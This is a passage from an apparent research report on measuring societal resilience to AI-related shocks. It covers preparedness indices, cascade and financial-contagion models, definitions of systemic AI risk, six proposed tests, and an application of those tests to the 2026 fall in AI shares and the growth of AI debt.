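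The health figures were easier to find because the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which covers 195 countries, publishes the scores behind its ranking. Gandhi and colleagues found no cybersecurity index with similarly useful detail, and many of the figures were out of date. Evidence on training for chemical and biological attacks was especially limited. One source was a survey of six hospitals in Queensland, two of which had held such training in the previous year.

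The biggest difficulty was the lack of a baseline for how much capacity is enough. Australia has fewer hospital beds than the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but that comparison doesn't show whether it has too few. Rankings can hide serious gaps for the same reason. Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of risky biological research, although it scored only 50% and did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In 2024, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, although only 15% of the country's government bodies met the required practices that year.

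A forecaster could set a baseline from a specific shock. Australia has about 27 million people, so 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people gives it 67,500. If nine in ten are normally full, 6,750 are free. Hospitals could then take in 5,000 victims of an attack at once, but not 20,000 unless they sent other patients home. Whether Australia has enough beds depends on how large an attack it wants to be ready for.

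The trial identified four areas where Australia could improve: medical stockpiles, screening and training for chemical and biological threats, the government's own cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity workforce. Such a list is useful to a government even without a baseline, because cheap improvements may be worth making at any level of risk.

### Companies that deploy AI agents

A country's exposure also depends on decisions made abroad. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, and cost the country more than A$1 billion. An assessment that covered only Australian institutions could miss this dependence.

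*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. It assesses how a company affects society's resilience, which can differ from the company's own. In the paper's example, a tobacco company might survive any recession and still harm its customers. The adapted framework has 16 indicators: four for vulnerability, four for coping capacity and eight for adaptive capacity. Most come from a set of recommended safeguards published by the University of California, Berkeley.

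They tried it on Microsoft, partly because the company publishes so much about its AI policies that any gaps would be more informative. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, read the passages that matched, and kept 142 excerpts as evidence.

On vulnerability, they found that Microsoft encourages customers to move from AI assistants to more autonomous "digital workers", and that it reviews many high-risk uses internally instead of banning them. On coping capacity, the documents describe thorough logging of what agents do but contain no commitment to shut agents down in an emergency or to compensate people whom agents harm. The evidence on adaptive capacity was strong for identity controls, which tie each agent to a set of permissions, and for testing before release, but weak for the disclosure of incidents.

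Simons and colleagues conclude that coverage was best where safeguards fit Microsoft's product strategy and weakest where they would conflict with its commercial interests. This is plausible, but they can't show from one case that it holds for other companies. They also describe Microsoft's profile as strongest on adaptive capacity, perhaps partly because half of the indicators are about adaptive capacity.

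They suggest that the amount of evidence for each indicator could become a rough measure of where safeguards fit a company's business. Their own counts need careful interpretation. Risk thresholds had the most matches (25), yet Microsoft does not rule out releasing a model that reaches its highest risk level. The 15 matches for "remediation" come from documents that mostly use the word for fixing security problems. The 23 matches for agents' autonomy count towards vulnerability, so more matches may mean more exposure.

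The study's main limitation is that public documents show what a company discloses, which may differ from what it does. Nobody has yet tested whether a second reader would classify the excerpts the same way. Simons and colleagues propose checking whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents in public databases. This would be a valuable test, but it would need a source that doesn't depend on companies' own reports, because companies that report their failures honestly would have more incidents on record.

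### Resist, absorb, recover and adapt

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, divide resilience into four functions. In a cyberattack on a hospital, they might work like this:

- **Resist:** Staff need a second proof of identity to log in, which makes it harder for attackers to get into their accounts.
- **Absorb:** The hospital isolates infected computers while backup systems keep critical services running.
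- **Recover:** Technicians rebuild the infected systems from offline copies without paying a ransom.
- **Adapt:** The hospital reports the attack to an official body, which uses the report to improve defences elsewhere.

These don't match the three qualities in Gandhi and colleagues' framework one to one. Absorbing and recovering both belong to coping capacity, while measures that help a society resist an attack mostly belong to adaptive capacity.

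Bengio and colleagues report that there is little concrete evidence on whether most such measures work against AI-related harms. Response plans for cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. Research on natural disasters, health and climate suggests that preparation reduces harm, and some of this probably applies to AI. For example, an offline backup should work just as well whether a person or an AI system wrote the malicious software. But lessons in spotting fake videos may lose their value as the fakes improve.

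AI also changes how much protection a given level of capacity provides. A tool that finds flaws in software helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. If attackers benefit more, a country could keep the same score for two years and be less safe at the end. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment describes a single point in time, so forecasters would need to repeat it often.

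### How weights can reverse a ranking

To rank countries, an analyst has to combine the indicators and decide how much each one matters. Two invented countries can illustrate this. Their scores are out of 100 and higher is always better, so a higher vulnerability score means a country is less vulnerable.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | 40 | 70 |
| Coping capacity | 80 | 50 |
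| Adaptive capacity | 50 | 60 |
| Average with equal weights | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Average with half the weight on coping | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Country B ranks higher with equal weights, but Country A ranks higher if coping capacity gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each. Nothing about either country has changed. If w is the weight on coping capacity and the other two share the rest equally, then

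A = 80w + 45(1 − w)

B = 50w + 65(1 − w)

The ranking reverses when w, the weight on coping capacity, passes 0.4. If all combinations of the three weights were equally likely, A would rank higher in about 38% of them. Publishing only the equal-weight ranking would hide how much it depends on the weights.

A simple average can also introduce unintended weights. Averaging the 16 indicators in the company version would give adaptive capacity half the weight, because it has eight of them. In the Australian trial, the same perfect score for communicating risks to the public appears under both coping and adaptive capacity, so a simple average would count it twice.

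Anyone who uses an average also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Bengio and colleagues describe how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. If the weakest part of a system limits the whole, its lowest score may matter more than its average. Ranking by lowest score puts B (50) above A (40), whatever the weights.

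Gandhi and colleagues note that choosing weights is especially hard when there is little data on past shocks. Experts can suggest weights, but these can only be checked against how countries fare in actual shocks. Until then, the safest comparisons are between countries where one scores at least as well as the other on every measure, because no choice of weights can reverse their order.

### How the Global Health Security Index fared against COVID-19

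COVID-19 tested the GHS Index, which supplied much of the health data for Australia. The index's first edition came out in October 2019, a few months before the virus spread around the world.

In early results, higher preparedness scores did not go with fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the two scores with COVID-19 deaths per head in the first half of 2020. The scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more recorded deaths, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.37. Agreement between two indices is therefore poor evidence that either can predict an outcome.

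*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the correlation between preparedness scores and death rates in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom changed during the pandemic. It was 0.52 early on, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

The link between GHS scores and deaths also depended on how researchers counted deaths, because countries with good health systems detect more of them and have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that a 10% higher GHS score was associated with 3% more reported deaths. After adjustment for missing data, it was associated with 7% fewer deaths, and after a further adjustment for age, with 10% fewer. Only the last figure was close to statistical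 significance. Differences in detection may also distort cyber data. Australian businesses reported more cyber incidents than the OECD average, which could mean they suffer more attacks or are better at noticing them.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), which compared 183 countries' scores with age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the normal level). The correlation was −0.39, and a link remained after the team adjusted for national income. But the link did not appear when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Two members of the team, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, had also written the 2021 edition of the index.

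A correlation of −0.39 is useful but weak. If scores and death rates both followed bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen countries would have the lower death rate about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score for government effectiveness, one small part of the index, had a correlation of −0.60, which raises that figure to about 70%. The score for emergency response operations had a correlation of only −0.03. The full index therefore predicted death rates less well than one of its parts, which suggests that its weights were poor for this purpose.

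Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, suspect that the index mainly reflects how developed a country is. In their study of 59 countries, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. Only two of the index's six categories were clearly linked to mortality in 2021: early detection, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and infrastructure. Their sample was smaller than Ledesma and colleagues' and tilted towards richer countries, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, a forecaster should check whether a preparedness score improves a forecast that already uses national income.

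The score left out some of what mattered most. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) identified five places that explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. After adjustment for age, they together had about 2 fewer deaths than normal per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, while everywhere else averaged 167 more. Four of the five are islands, and islands had far fewer excess deaths overall, so geography probably explains part of the gap. Australia's shortage of hospital beds mattered less because the country kept most of the virus out, but closing the border would not stop a cyberattack.

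### Turning a score into a forecast

Even a perfect measure of resilience would leave out how likely the shock is. Suppose a country with a high score has a 30% chance of a major cyberattack within five years, and a 10% chance that such an attack would close its hospitals for more than a week. A country with a low score has a 5% chance of an attack and a 40% chance that it would close the hospitals for that long. The more resilient country is then more likely to have a long closure caused by an attack, with a probability of 3% compared with 2%.

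To estimate the chance of failure after an attack, researchers need to compare scores with what happened in real shocks. The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage could serve as a first test, even though AI did not cause it, because the same faulty update reached many countries on the same day. Researchers could score each country using only data from before that month, then measure how long its airlines, banks and hospitals took to restore normal service. They would have to allow for how many computers in each country ran the software, since a country with few such computers would recover quickly whatever its score. They would need about 50 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the one Ledesma and colleagues found.

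The score should also predict outcomes better than simpler measures, such as national income or government effectiveness alone. If it did, the researchers could turn it into probabilities by counting outcomes. If 3 of 30 high-scoring countries and 12 of 30 low-scoring ones lost an important service for more than a week, the estimates would be 10% and 40%. Those estimates would apply only to similar outages. Because the researchers would have chosen the score's weights knowing the results, they would need to publish the weights and probabilities before the next large outage and then check them against what happened.

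## Telling a systemic AI risk from a manageable disruption

Scores like the GHS Index describe the country that suffers a shock, but the damage also depends on whether the shock spreads. A ransomware attack on one hospital is a local problem if neighbouring hospitals can take its patients, but it becomes a national one if the failure spreads to them.

### How one failure becomes many

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure then causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first, is

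1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

| R | Expected total number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 | No limit |

Small changes in R matter a great deal when R is near 1. Reducing R from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the expected damage. If R is 1 or higher, a cascade can keep growing until someone intervenes or little is left to break.

Statisticians call this model a branching process. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies it to blackouts, where R is below 1, so every cascade eventually dies out. The model leaves out the physics of the grid, but researchers can estimate R from a fairly small set of outages and use it to predict how often large cascades will happen.

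The average can be misleading, because most cascades are much smaller. If R is 0.9 and the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the average cascade has ten failures, but 41% stop at the first and more than half stop at one or two. Three cascades in a row would all be that small about one time in six, so three minor incidents would offer little reassurance.

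Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, measured R for a power grid using 14 years of records from a large North American utility. They treated outages less than an hour apart as part of the same cascade. Of 6,687 cascades, 84% did not spread beyond the lines that failed at the start, and R was 0.28. Knock-on failures more than doubled the chance of losing more than one line, from 12% to 26%, and increased the chance of losing more than five lines more than tenfold, from 0.2% to 2.7%.

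R was also higher in cascades with at least one weather-related outage (0.55) than in those with none (0.13). The higher figure probably overstates knock-on failures, because a storm can bring down two lines separately within an hour and the method counts the second as a result of the first. Still, a forecaster who estimates R from ordinary days may badly underestimate it for a crisis.

### Why links that share losses can spread them

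Banks lend to one another partly to share risk. Suppose one bank fails and cannot repay its loans. Ten other banks can each lose 10 before they fail too. The failed bank may have borrowed from all ten, or from only two that have no dealings with the other eight.

| Unpaid loans | Borrowed from ten banks | Borrowed from two banks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Each loses 5 and none fails | Each loses 25 and both fail |
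| 150 | Each loses 15 and all ten fail | Each loses 75 and both fail |

If all ten banks share the loss, they all survive a loss of up to 100, the most they can absorb between them, and all fail if it is larger. If only two of them are lenders, the depositors and other creditors of those two banks bear whatever the two can't absorb, and the other eight banks are safe.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi prove a general version of this result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015). Dense links between banks make the system more stable when losses are smaller than its spare funds, but more fragile when losses are larger. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had earlier called such networks "robust-yet-fragile".

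Banks that hold similar investments are in more danger than the table suggests. If a recession has already cut each bank's spare funds from 10 to 4, a loss of 50 shared among ten banks would ruin them all. Jackson and Pernoud (2020) explain in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* that similar investments can cancel the benefit of having many partners. They add that banks may choose to hold similar investments because a government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together.

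A financial crisis can start without any investment losing value. Jackson and Pernoud describe a ring of banks in which each owes the next more than its own investments are worth. All the banks are solvent if every bank pays, but if none pays, none has enough money to pay, so a loss of confidence is enough to make them all default. The banks can remove this danger by cancelling their circular debts.

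These models are about debts, so their exact thresholds don't apply to hospitals or power companies, but it is still useful to compare the size of a shock with the total spare capacity. Hospitals that take one another's patients are safer when one hospital's software fails, but this doesn't help when the same software fails in all of them, because no hospital can take the others' patients.

### What counts as systemic

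*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the idea of systemic risk to finance. In one of the most cited definitions, Kaufman and Scott define it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to some of its parts. Under a 2010 EU regulation, the disruption must also be capable of seriously harming the wider economy. Under either definition, a single bank's failure counts as systemic only if it threatens much more than that bank's own customers.

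The EU's AI Act uses a different definition of systemic risk, which covers only general-purpose AI models. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

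Hacker and colleagues call this definition too narrow. A small model that runs part of a country's critical infrastructure could do more harm than a huge one that few people rely on. A model can also lose its "most advanced" status when a competitor releases a better one, though the danger from it hasn't changed. They accept that a law may reasonably place its heaviest duties on a few large developers, for example to spare small firms, but they object to writing that limit into the definition of the risk.

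They are right about this, at least for forecasting. Suppose thousands of hospitals use an old, small model to calculate drug doses, and an update introduces an error. The training threshold would not reveal the danger, because it measures only how much computing went into a model, not how many people depend on it.

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) instead criticize the Act's definition for largely ignoring cascades. This is only partly fair. They quote the words about harm to health, safety and society but leave out the requirement that the risk can spread. That requirement covers an error that passes from a model into the products built on it, but doesn't clearly cover a failure that passes from one hospital to the next.

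Hacker and colleagues propose looking for systemic risk at four levels:

| Level | How the failure arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations rely on one model | The same biased output affects hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Similar models fail in the same way at the same time | Trading systems trained on similar data all sell at once |
| Model and platform | A platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | X spreads sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent |
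| Model and institution | A model becomes part of how an institution makes decisions | Predictive policing keeps sending officers to the same districts |

The hospital error belongs to the first level. The levels help identify risks that a regulator of individual models would miss, but they don't show how serious each risk is. Hacker and colleagues count large-scale discrimination, widespread false information and environmental damage as systemic, arguing that each affects many people, harms society collectively and is hard to reverse.

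That is broader than a forecaster of resilience needs. If a hiring tool unfairly rejects a million applicants, the harm is very large, but courts and regulators may still be able to stop it and compensate the victims. A disruption is manageable if existing institutions can contain and repair it while they keep working. A manageable harm can still be unacceptable, and people may have good reasons to prevent it before a less likely systemic one.

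*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term differently again, for harms that no single actor intends and that come from the way AI fits into society, including mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Two forecasters could therefore give very different probabilities of a "systemic AI failure" even if they expect the same events.

### What AI adds

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system. In a report by its scientific advisers, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, name five established sources of systemic risk in finance:

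- Banks owe money that customers can withdraw at once, but hold assets that they can't sell quickly.
- Many institutions are exposed to the same danger.
- Institutions are connected, so losses pass between them.
- A critical service has few suppliers.
- Heavy borrowing magnifies both booms and busts.

They then list eleven features of AI that could make these worse. Four of them can cause many institutions to go wrong at the same time: a few companies supply the leading models, institutions use similar models, people trust the output too much, and models trained on past data perform poorly in unprecedented events. AI can also spread harm quickly by speeding up transactions, strengthening criminals and hostile states, and producing convincing false information.

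Three more features make problems harder to detect. AI systems are difficult to monitor, people can use them to conceal information, and nobody can fully explain why they produce a particular output. The eleventh feature is unsettled law, because a court ruling on training data or liability could damage a provider that many firms depend on. Cecchetti and colleagues add two features that might appear later: AI that escapes human control, and reliance on AI so complete that people can no longer do the work themselves.

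They judge that the difficulty of monitoring AI worsens all five sources of risk, while the small number of providers and the similarity of models each worsen four. These ratings are not measurements. They also warn that these counts don't measure severity, so a feature that worsens two sources could be more dangerous than one that worsens four.

Automated trading has already caused "flash crashes", in which prices plunge within minutes, but Cecchetti and colleagues report that prices have quickly recovered and few institutions have suffered. They worry that AI will bring similar speed to other parts of the financial system, which have less experience of stopping rapid disruptions.

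### Six tests

These sources suggest six tests for judging whether an AI failure would be systemic. The combined list is new to this report, and nobody has checked it against a large set of past failures.

| Test | What to measure | Sign that the risk is manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Shared dependence | The share of a service that relies on the same model, host or supplier, directly or indirectly | The rest of the service could meet essential needs if the largest supplier failed |
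| Lack of substitutes | How long staff take, in a drill, to restore a basic service without the failed system | They restore it before the interruption does serious harm |
| Spread faster than response | How long a failed system stays connected, and how many others it disrupts in that time | It disrupts fewer than one other system on average |
| Self-reinforcing feedback | The size of each round of losses compared with the one before | The rounds get smaller without emergency measures |
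| Damage to the institutions that make repairs | The backlog of repairs, and how far repair teams rely on the failed system | The backlog shrinks while the shock is still going on |
| Irreversibility | The share of the service restored after a fixed period, and what nobody can restore | The service returns to normal at a cost that institutions can afford |

**Shared dependence.** This test combines the common exposures that worry the ESRB's advisers with Hacker and colleagues' first two levels. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious AI error on a given day. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten banks err on the same day is 1 in 10^20. If all ten use one model and every error comes from it, the chance is 1%. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so a regulator who tracks only the average would miss the difference.

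Counting brand names can understate how much a society depends on a single AI model, because two products may run on the same one. Kolt and colleagues add that an attack that works on one model may also work on others with a similar design. Asking every supplier which models and data centres it uses would give a better measure, though some suppliers may not know.

**Lack of substitutes.** Cecchetti and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT had more than 60% of generative AI subscriptions. If a supplier with 60% of a market fails, the others have to serve two and a half times their usual number of customers to replace it. If a supplier with 20% fails, they have to serve only a quarter more. Market share is a rough guide, because many customers can manage for a day without a chatbot, while a hospital can't manage for long without its patient records.

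A drill is more informative than a written plan, because staff who last filled in a paper chart ten years ago may be much slower than the plan assumes. The substitute also has to work for everyone at once. After the CrowdStrike outage, technicians had to fix each affected computer by hand, which is easy for one office but slow for millions of machines.

One sign of a systemic risk is that it spreads faster than regulators can respond. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators have to act early in a cascade, even with incomplete information, because the same action may be useless later. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread.

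A slower response can let a failure spread much further. Suppose an infected computer infects another every four hours, on average, until technicians disconnect it. If they take two hours, R (the average number of computers that each infected computer infects) is 0.5, and the expected total is 2 computers, including the first. If they take 3.6 hours, which is less than twice as long, R is 0.9 and the expected total is 10, five times as many. If they take more than four hours, R is above 1 and the infection can keep growing.

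Official reporting deadlines are too slow to help contain an AI incident in progress. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, gives companies up to two days to report that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Containment depends on people and software that can act within minutes or hours, though the reports can help prevent the next incident.

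Kolt and colleagues suggest that automated oversight may be necessary where human review is too slow. But such oversight can make shared dependence worse. If the monitoring software runs on the same model as the system it checks, both may miss the same fault.

**Self-reinforcing feedback.** Jackson and Pernoud describe how a bank in trouble sells its assets quickly, which lowers their price and weakens other banks that hold them, so those banks have to sell too. If each 1% fall in price leads to sales that lower it by another 0.6%, an initial fall of 1% becomes 2.5%, by the same formula as for cascades. If the sales lower it by another 1% or more, the fall continues until new buyers appear or an authority halts trading.

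AI can create slower loops as well. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers rely on the predictions, which influences actual prices, and those prices become data for the next predictions. Errors may also build up when developers train new models on the output of old ones, though Kolt and colleagues note that AI-generated data has been central to some of the biggest improvements in models. To judge whether a loop poses a systemic risk, the forecaster therefore needs to find out whether errors are growing from one round to the next.

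One test is whether a disruption damages the institutions that would repair it. None of the sources states this as a separate test. Hacker and colleagues come closest when they describe systemic harm as the collapse of social or institutional functions. Kolt and colleagues mention power cuts that bring down the internet, with the internet outage then causing more power cuts. In that situation, an engineer who needs a network connection to restart a substation can't restore the power or the internet.

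Suppose an attack damages 100 systems a week and technicians can repair 120. The country is under strain, but it keeps up. If the attack also disables the technicians' tools and they can repair only 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week, even though the number of systems damaged each week hasn't changed. Technicians who fall behind also take longer to disconnect infected machines. In the earlier example, a delay of five hours instead of two would raise R from 0.5 to 1.25, which could turn a contained failure into one that keeps spreading.

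For this reason, damage to repairers may be the most important of the six signs. Qing China gives some support for this, since droughts there became far more dangerous once the state granaries were empty.

**Irreversibility.** Hacker and colleagues make irreversibility one of their four criteria for systemic risk, and the Code of Practice sets its shortest reporting deadline for irreversible disruption. For a forecaster, though, whether the society's main functions return is a more useful measure, because almost every serious disaster does some harm that nobody can undo, such as deaths.

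A shock's size is separate from its permanence. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. A much smaller shock can also do permanent harm, such as destroying the only copy of a country's land records. Inexpensive offline backups would make that loss reversible.

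### Reading the tests together

Failing one test rarely makes a risk systemic. A flash crash spreads faster than people can respond and feeds on itself, but trading firms usually survive and prices recover. The CrowdStrike outage was expensive but manageable. Many organizations depended on the same software, and the faulty update spread before anyone could stop it. But the affected computers did not damage others, CrowdStrike withdrew the update, and technicians could repair the machines.

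The 2008 financial crisis was a systemic failure of the banks but a manageable disruption for most states. Many banks had invested in similar mortgages, forced sales pushed prices down further, and the largest banks had no ready substitutes. Yet most governments kept collecting taxes and paying pensions, and they could borrow enough to rescue their banks.

Adding up failed tests would not give a probability, because the tests overlap and some combinations are worse than others. For example, a service that depends on one supplier usually has few substitutes, so it is likely to fail both tests. A failure that spreads quickly and also stops repairers from working is more dangerous than the two problems added together, because each makes the other worse.

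### Slow erosion

The six tests suit failures that develop over hours, days or months. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) contrasts sudden failures, such as a blackout in a power grid run by AI, with harms that gradually weaken a society, such as social media algorithms that increase political polarisation.

Slow erosion can do lasting damage, even though it passes a test based on speed because there is always time to respond. If the share of national income that people earn from work fell by 2% a year, no single year would look like a crisis, but after 30 years the share would be 45% lower.

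Kulveit and colleagues (2025) set out the best-known argument of this kind, which they call gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI becomes better and cheaper at this work, they need people less and have less reason to look after them. The effects could reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from AI could gain influence over laws, which could then favour further automation. People could lose their influence without any AI system rebelling, through a long series of decisions that each seemed sensible.

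Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes the process worse but omit feedback that would slow it down. People organise, strike, vote and refuse to use technologies they dislike. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds, so some would see the effects elsewhere before going as far themselves. Jedlička expects such reactions to begin before or during the spread of advanced AI and to change its course in ways a smooth projection can't capture.

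This is a fair criticism of any forecast that just extends a trend. The Chartists and the American reformers of the Progressive Era pushed for change rather than wait for conditions to get worse. But workers then had leverage because employers and armies needed them, and gradual disempowerment is a theory about losing that leverage. Resistance could succeed while people's labour and taxes still matter but could fail after that, so the disagreement is largely about when resistance would come.

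Jedlička also allows for major social conflict, and suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives. A country might avoid gradual disempowerment by going through a period of unrest that is itself dangerous.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a third view, comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. On their account, putting a capability to use takes much longer than inventing it, because organisations have to change how they work and high-stakes uses require proof of reliability. People would have time to adapt, and many would move into jobs supervising AI. Rapid progress in what models can do doesn't by itself refute this view, which is mainly about how quickly and safely people put those capabilities to use.

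| View | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Income from work and taxes on it shrink, governments respond less to voters, and organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't | People keep their economic and political influence even where AI does most of the work |
| Societies react in time | Strikes, elections or laws change how important sectors use AI, and the changes last | Protests are common, but governments and companies soon resume what they were doing |
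| Normal technology | High-stakes uses lag years behind capabilities, and existing regulators and courts deal with most accidents | Institutions quickly hand over important decisions with little human checking |

Adoption figures alone can't show whether AI poses a systemic risk or a manageable disruption. Cecchetti and colleagues report that 13% of EU companies outside finance used some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. That share is low, but at the same rate of growth it would pass half by 2027. The figures also put a company that uses AI to draft emails in the same category as one that lets it decide whom to lend to. It would be more useful to count the decisions that AI makes without human approval and how often people overturn them.

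The three views may be hard to tell apart for years, since all of them allow for growing use of AI and some public opposition. The most informative cases will be attempts by a government, company or profession to take back a task it has given to AI. If these attempts succeed at a reasonable cost, people still have the means to correct mistakes. If they become rarer, more expensive and less successful, even while every service runs smoothly, that would be evidence for gradual disempowerment.

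## Applying the tests to AI events of 2026

This section is a first trial of the six tests on four disruptions from 2026: a fall in AI companies' shares, two flaws in the software behind many websites, a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and job losses. A case passes a test if it shows the sign of a manageable risk. Because none of the four has brought down a whole system, the trial can show how to apply the tests but not whether they would have identified a real systemic failure.

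### The July fall in AI shares and the growth of AI debt

On Friday 17 July, an index of chipmakers' shares closed just over 20% below its late-June record, after losing about 10% in a week. CNA's *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* describes two likely triggers. The Chinese startup Moonshot had unveiled a very large AI model with downloadable weights, and Bloomberg had reported that Google's next flagship model was months late. The pressure came from share prices based on expectations of near-perfect demand for chips, and from investors who had bought with borrowed money.

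Other markets hardly moved. The broad S&P 500 lost 0.1% in July, while the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost more than 7%, according to Insider.gr's *Το μεγάλο sell off στις μετοχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. On 17 July, the yield on ten-year American government bonds changed by a hundredth of a percentage point (Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Fall to Bear-Market Brink in AI Unwind*).

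The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, discussed AI several times during the year. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), published in April, called the valuations of American AI companies "particularly stretched". The committee also found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, though it expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly. The events of July didn't test this finding, because it concerned how financial firms use AI rather than how investors value AI companies.

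The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for September concluded that forced selling had made the July fall worse but that there was "no spillover to core markets", such as those for government bonds, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. The committee also warned that a sharper fall could still come.

By November the Bank of England was more worried. That month's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that spillovers had been limited, but that the way companies were financing AI made it "increasingly likely for stress in one area to propagate to another". Companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt by early September, more than double the total for 2025 (ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*). The debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the "hyperscalers",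 the largest builders of AI data centres, had passed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

The September and November judgements are compatible, because one describes a past shock and the other a possible larger one. In the earlier example, ten banks could share a loss of 50 without harm, but sharing a loss of 150 ruined them all. We would expect a calm July from a robust system, but also from one that fails only above some threshold. A second test came in November, when companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week. Prices partly recovered and the damage again spread little, but this shock may also have been below the threshold.

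AI finance clearly fails the test of shared dependence. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) estimates that AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, up from a quarter in 2022, and that the S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's shares. If the AI companies in the index lost half their value, the world's shares would lose about an eighth of theirs from that alone. Some technology companies also invest in AI developers that then buy their products, so a single disappointment could cut the revenue of many firms at once.

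July's fall in AI shares passed the next three tests. Investors had substitutes, and moved money into software, finance and property companies. The selling barely spread beyond AI shares. Falling prices forced indebted investors to sell, creating a feedback loop, but it faded while markets kept working. A common measure of expected volatility rose above 20 in July but ended the month near 16.

The fifth test concerns the banks and governments that would have to repair the damage. The events of July didn't harm them, but according to the November report, rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to future shocks. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank also plans to reduce capital requirements for some domestically focused lenders. That could leave those lenders with less capital to absorb losses, although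 the Bank judges the banking system resilient.

The July fall in chip shares also did little lasting harm, since the shares were still up more than 60% for the year afterwards. Bad debts would be harder to recover from. A data centre that can't support the latest chips may lose much of its value, and lenders would then get less back if the borrower defaulted.

The Bank has modelled a much worse fall, in which American shares lose 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rise sharply. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that drop comes from more expensive credit and just over a third from lower share prices, which suggests that forecasters should watch AI companies' borrowing more closely than their share prices. British banks had already withstood stress tests at least as severe. But the scenario assumes that government bond markets keep working, and the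 Bank says the consequences could be more serious if they don't.

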